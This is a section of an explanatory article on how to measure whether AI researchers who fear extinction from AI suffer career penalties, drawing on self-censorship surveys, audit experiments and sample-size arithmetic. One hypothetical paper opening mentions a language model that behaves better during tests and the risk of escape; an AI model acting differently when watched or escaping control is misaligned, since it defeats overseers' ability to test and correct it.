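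Counting accounts from the same person or organization as separate pieces of evidence would make the case look stronger than it is. Krueger's testimony in Canada, his interview with Mattila, *Diary of a Doomer* and his *New Scientist* article all draw on his own experience. He also co-wrote the interview study by Field and colleagues, although its remark about being derided as a crackpot came from a doctoral student. Bensinger and Soares, who both described worried people keeping quiet, are from MIRI.

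As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment or a long-term study that measures whether AI researchers who are concerned about extinction suffer a career penalty. Such a study could exist under an unfamiliar name or be unpublished.

### Fear and penalties in other disciplines

Researchers have studied similar questions in psychology, where some conclusions about sex and race are taboo. In late 2021, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues invited 4,603 professors at 133 universities to take a survey for *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), and 470 answered at least some of it. The professors rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would risk by sharing their own beliefs about ten controversial conclusions. On the same scale, they rated how far they would support various actions against a scholar who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation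 for certain differences between groups.

| Consequence | Average fear for oneself | Average support for doing it to the scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64.5 | 11.0 |
| Ostracism | 54.8 | 14.6 |
| Pejorative labels | 53.3 | 10.2 |
| Career damage (for the scholar, not being hired or promoted) | 44.8 | 14.7 |
| Harm to students and colleagues by association | 40.9 | 5.3 |
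| Being fired | 17.6 | 6.5 |

Professors feared each of these consequences much more than they supported it. They may have overestimated their colleagues' hostility, but even a small hostile minority could justify the fear, since one determined opponent can sometimes block a candidate. Even anonymously, some respondents may have been unwilling to admit that they would punish a colleague. The survey measured fear and stated attitudes, so it cannot show how often psychologists lost jobs or promotions.

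Tenured and untenured professors scored almost the same for self-censorship (40.0 and 40.6), which is evidence against the idea that tenure frees people to speak. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure offers no protection from the consequences professors feared most, which were ostracism, name-calling and social media attacks. However, all the untenured respondents already had faculty posts, and a doctoral student who depends on one adviser's letter may well be more frightened than any of them.

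The figures probably do not carry over to machine learning. A psychologist who breaks one of these taboos risks being called a racist or a sexist, whereas a computer scientist who fears extinction is more likely to seem silly, at least to colleagues who haven't adopted the TESCREAL argument. The method carries over better. Someone could ask machine learning professors how much they would fear admitting that they worry about extinction, and how willing they would be to hire a qualified candidate who admitted it. If the professors were very afraid to admit it but quite willing to hire the candidate, that would suggest some of the fear is unnecessary.

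Ridicule is more of a problem for academics who study UFOs. Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell surveyed tenured and tenure-track faculty in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities. According to the University of Virginia's *UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They've Had Strange Sightings* (2023), nearly 40,000 people received the survey email and 1,549 answered, about 4%. Many others apparently took it for spam. The publisher's press release, *Unidentified aerial phenomena observations reported by almost one-fifth of academic survey respondents*, gives results for 1,460 respondents, of whom 19% said that they or someone they knew had seen an unidentified aerial phenomenon and 37% had some interest in researching the subject.

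These figures describe experience and curiosity, and people curious about UFOs were probably more likely to reply. The evidence about stigma comes from individual comments. One respondent used to tell people about two sightings, but stopped because listeners "thought I was crazy or lying". Another academic wrote to the researchers, "Tenure might be tricky for you – good luck." The first comment describes actual ridicule, but the second only predicts a penalty. The survey did not track the careers of people who studied the subject. Extinction concern, like UFOs, reminds people of science fiction, but it has the support of Turing Award winners and well-funded employers, so it should be easier to admit to.

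Climate science offers a different kind of evidence, because researchers can check old predictions. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In 2001, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Brysse and O'Reilly also interviewed scientists who work on the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' own best guesses about the climate were often bleaker than the scenarios they published.

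Fear of looking foolish may be part of the reason. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". But Brysse and colleagues think the main cause is scientists' own values, such as restraint and dispassion. They point out that many geologists resisted the theory that a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it was so dramatic, even though no industry or political party was pressing them to.

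Brysse and colleagues inferred restraint from predictions and interviews, but did not measure the fear of a career penalty or the penalty itself. A writer at RealClimate, a blog about climate science, was unconvinced by their inference and thought the examples showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The dinosaur case is the most relevant to AI. If scientists distrust dramatic claims in general, a professor might mark down a candidate who fears extinction from AI without having anything against "doomers" in particular. An experiment would need to distinguish these two reactions.

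### An experiment with job candidates

An audit experiment could measure a career penalty by showing professors applications that are identical except for one randomly varied detail. *Are scientists biased against Christians?* (Barnes, Truong and colleagues, 2020) used this method with American biology professors. Each professor received one application to a doctoral programme and rated how competent, hireable and likeable the student was. In the first experiment, which involved 494 professors, the student was president of a Christian association, an atheist association or a general activities association. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three.

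In the second experiment, 261 other professors rated a student who had been on either a mission trip with Campus Crusade for Christ, an evangelical organisation, or a service trip with UNICEF. They gave the evangelical student lower ratings on all three measures. The gap in hireability was 0.41 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium. The reference letters also differed, with one praising the student's faith and the other her commitment to service, so the trip may not have been the whole cause.

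Barnes and colleagues also asked 664 biology students about bias, and 52% disagreed with the statement that discrimination against Christians was not a problem in science. The experiments did find bias, but it was narrower than the students feared. Similarly, professors might penalize a candidate who expects to die in an extinction, but not one who thinks the risk is worth studying.

To run such an audit in machine learning, an investigator would first write a file for a candidate for an assistant professorship, with a publication list, a research plan and extracts from letters. The candidate should be good but not outstanding, because an outstanding record can hide bias. Barnes and colleagues had six biology professors read their draft and adjusted it until the student seemed qualified but unremarkable. The investigator would then write four versions of one sentence in the candidate's personal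 statement.

| Version | The candidate runs a discussion group on |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Good practice in research software |
| Extinction concern | Preventing human extinction from AI |
| Unrelated concern | Preparing for a solar storm that disables power grids for years |
| Open scepticism | Why fears of extinction from AI are unfounded |

A separate group of professors should first rate how unusual and alarming each subject sounds, and the investigator should replace the solar storm if it seems much more or less odd than extinction. Each professor in the main experiment would then receive one file at random and say whether they would shortlist the candidate. Seeing only one version would make the purpose harder to guess. The sender of the invitation also matters, because Krueger's name would immediately reveal the purpose. Barnes and colleagues had their invitation sent by the one member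 of their team who had never published on religious students.

Suppose professors shortlisted 30% of the neutral candidates and 20% of those concerned about extinction. If they also shortlisted 20% of the candidates worried about solar storms, the penalty would apply to unusual or dramatic concerns in general; if they shortlisted 30%, it would be specific to extinction. The shortlisting rate for candidates sceptical of extinction risk would show whether professors punish one side of the argument or anyone who brings it up.

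Even a clear penalty might be a fair judgement of the candidate's choice of research problems. To test this, the investigator could run the experiment once with the candidate's concern about AI risk shown by membership of a spare-time discussion group, and once with it in the research plan. A penalty that appeared only for the research plan might reflect doubts about the research, while one that also appeared for the discussion group would look much more like stigma.

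An audit would leave out the visits, arguments and votes of a real search. Professors who rate an invented application have nothing at stake, so they might be more careless or better behaved than usual. The method also misses anything that happens before the application arrives, including a lukewarm letter from an adviser who dislikes the candidate's views.

### An experiment with a paper's opening

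An investigator could apply the same idea to conference papers by varying only the paragraph that explains why the work matters. The best model is *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether reviewers mark down a paper after learning that another conference has rejected it. The researchers collected 19 unpublished machine learning papers and invited students at five leading American universities to review one each, for the chance to become an ICML reviewer. Some students, chosen at random, saw a signal that their paper was a resubmission, but none knew that the experiment was testing the effect of that signal.

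Among 133 reviewers, those who saw the signal gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). One short piece of information can thus lower the score of an unchanged paper. All the reviewers were beginners, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn against assuming that experienced ones would react the same way. But they also estimate that about 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior, so beginners' reactions matter.

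To test for a penalty for concern about extinction, the investigator would collect unpublished papers on the reliability of AI systems, with their authors' consent, and give each paper four alternative openings. For a paper about a language model that behaves better during tests, the neutral opening would mention only unreliable tests, and the second would add the risk of escape and extinction. The third would say that nobody could trust such a model to restart power grids after a catastrophic solar storm. The fourth would say that extinction is a fantasy and that unreliable tests are the real problem. The openings should be equally long and equally confident, and the investigator should assign them to reviewers at random.

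Reviewers usually score several qualities separately, which would help show whether a penalty is fair. A reviewer who finds the extinction scenario far-fetched may reasonably give the paper a lower score for significance. But the experiments are the same in every version, so a lower score for technical quality would be hard to defend. In the resubmission experiment, the score for quality fell more than the scores for originality, clarity or significance.

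The experiment would stop before reviewers talk to each other, and talking could make a penalty larger or smaller. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study in which medical school faculty saw random scores presented as other reviewers' scores, and 47% changed their own, almost always towards the ones shown. Similarly, one reviewer who scoffed at extinction might lead the others to lower their scores, or two who did not care about it might lead the scoffer to raise theirs.

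A cheaper version would use AI reviewers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave them papers that were identical except for a statement about AI use. The reviewers showed no bias when AI had only assisted with the research, but they rated papers lower when the statement described an AI agent doing more of the work. Someone could replace the statement with the four openings and have results within days. Those results would be about language models, though, and the study did not compare its AI reviewers with human ones.

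### How many ratings or papers it would take

Small experiments can easily miss a real penalty. When the outcome is a yes or no, such as shortlisting or acceptance, a standard formula gives the number of ratings needed for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates the investigator wants to distinguish. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which is a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is no penalty. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the penalty if it is as large as supposed. The first bracket squared is 7.85.

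For shortlisting rates of 20% and 30%, the second bracket is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, and the difference squared is 0.01. The required sample is 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 ratings for each version. For acceptance rates of 25% and 30%, it is 7.85 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 papers for each version. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) give a slightly longer formula in *Statistical primer* that yields almost the same numbers. They point out that halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

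An audit with all four versions would therefore need about 1,160 professors. That means about 6,100 invitations at the 19% response rate of Barnes and colleagues' first experiment, and more than 17,000 at the rate of their second. A study with 100 professors per version would have only about a 37% chance of detecting the drop from 30% to 20%, so failing to find a drop would not be a reason to think there was no penalty.

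A large enough sample would be even harder to get for papers. Safety made up 8.3% of the papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026. If its share of submissions was similar, ICML received about 2,000 safety papers that year, but an experiment comparing just two openings would need 2,500. Few authors would let a conference rewrite their introduction for a randomized experiment. Investigators also could not rely on a few striking rejections, because chance plays a large part in these decisions.

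A study that collects scores needs fewer people than one that collects yes-or-no decisions, because scores register small changes of opinion. Detecting a gap as large as the one Barnes and colleagues found in hireability would take only about 94 professors per version. Several reviewers can also score different versions of the same paper, which removes much of the variation due to paper quality. But hiring is a yes-or-no decision, and a small drop in the average score on a seven-point scale may not change who gets a job.

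Whoever ran these experiments would probably have a view about extinction, as the survey teams did. Clark and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. If a sceptic and a "doomer" agreed beforehand on the wording, the sample and what would count as a penalty, both would find it harder to dismiss the result.

### Following PhD graduates

Neither experiment would observe a real career. To do that, an investigator would have to follow new PhD graduates for perhaps seven years, long enough for some to come up for tenure. The study should start before they apply for jobs, so that success or failure cannot affect what they remember. Each participant would report confidentially how likely they think extinction is, whether their adviser and colleagues know their view, and whether they want an academic post.

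The investigator would then match each openly concerned graduate with others from similar departments who have the same speciality, a comparable publication record and the same wish to stay in academia. Some matches should hold the concern privately, and others should not hold it. It would also help to include open sceptics, and graduates known for an unrelated and equally unusual cause. The study should record applications, interviews, offers and grants as well as jobs, because a graduate who turns down a university for an AI company has not suffered a penalty.

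The most useful comparison would be between people who are openly concerned and people who are just as concerned but say nothing. Any difference in their careers could be a penalty for speaking up. It could also reflect temperament, since people who voice their concern might be blunt in job interviews too. Or the cause could run the other way. A student with a brilliant record risks less by being frank, which would make frankness look good for a career. Matching can account only for differences that the investigator has measured, while random assignment in an experiment also balances unmeasured differences on average.

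A matched study also loses participants, so Hickey and colleagues advise dividing the required sample by the share expected to remain. If a fifth of the graduates dropped out, the study would need to recruit about 363 per group instead of 290. If a fifth of those recruited also had no suitable match, it would need about 450. Finding 450 openly concerned graduates who all want academic jobs could take many years. By the time the last of them came up for tenure, opinion in the field might have changed so much that the results no longer applied.
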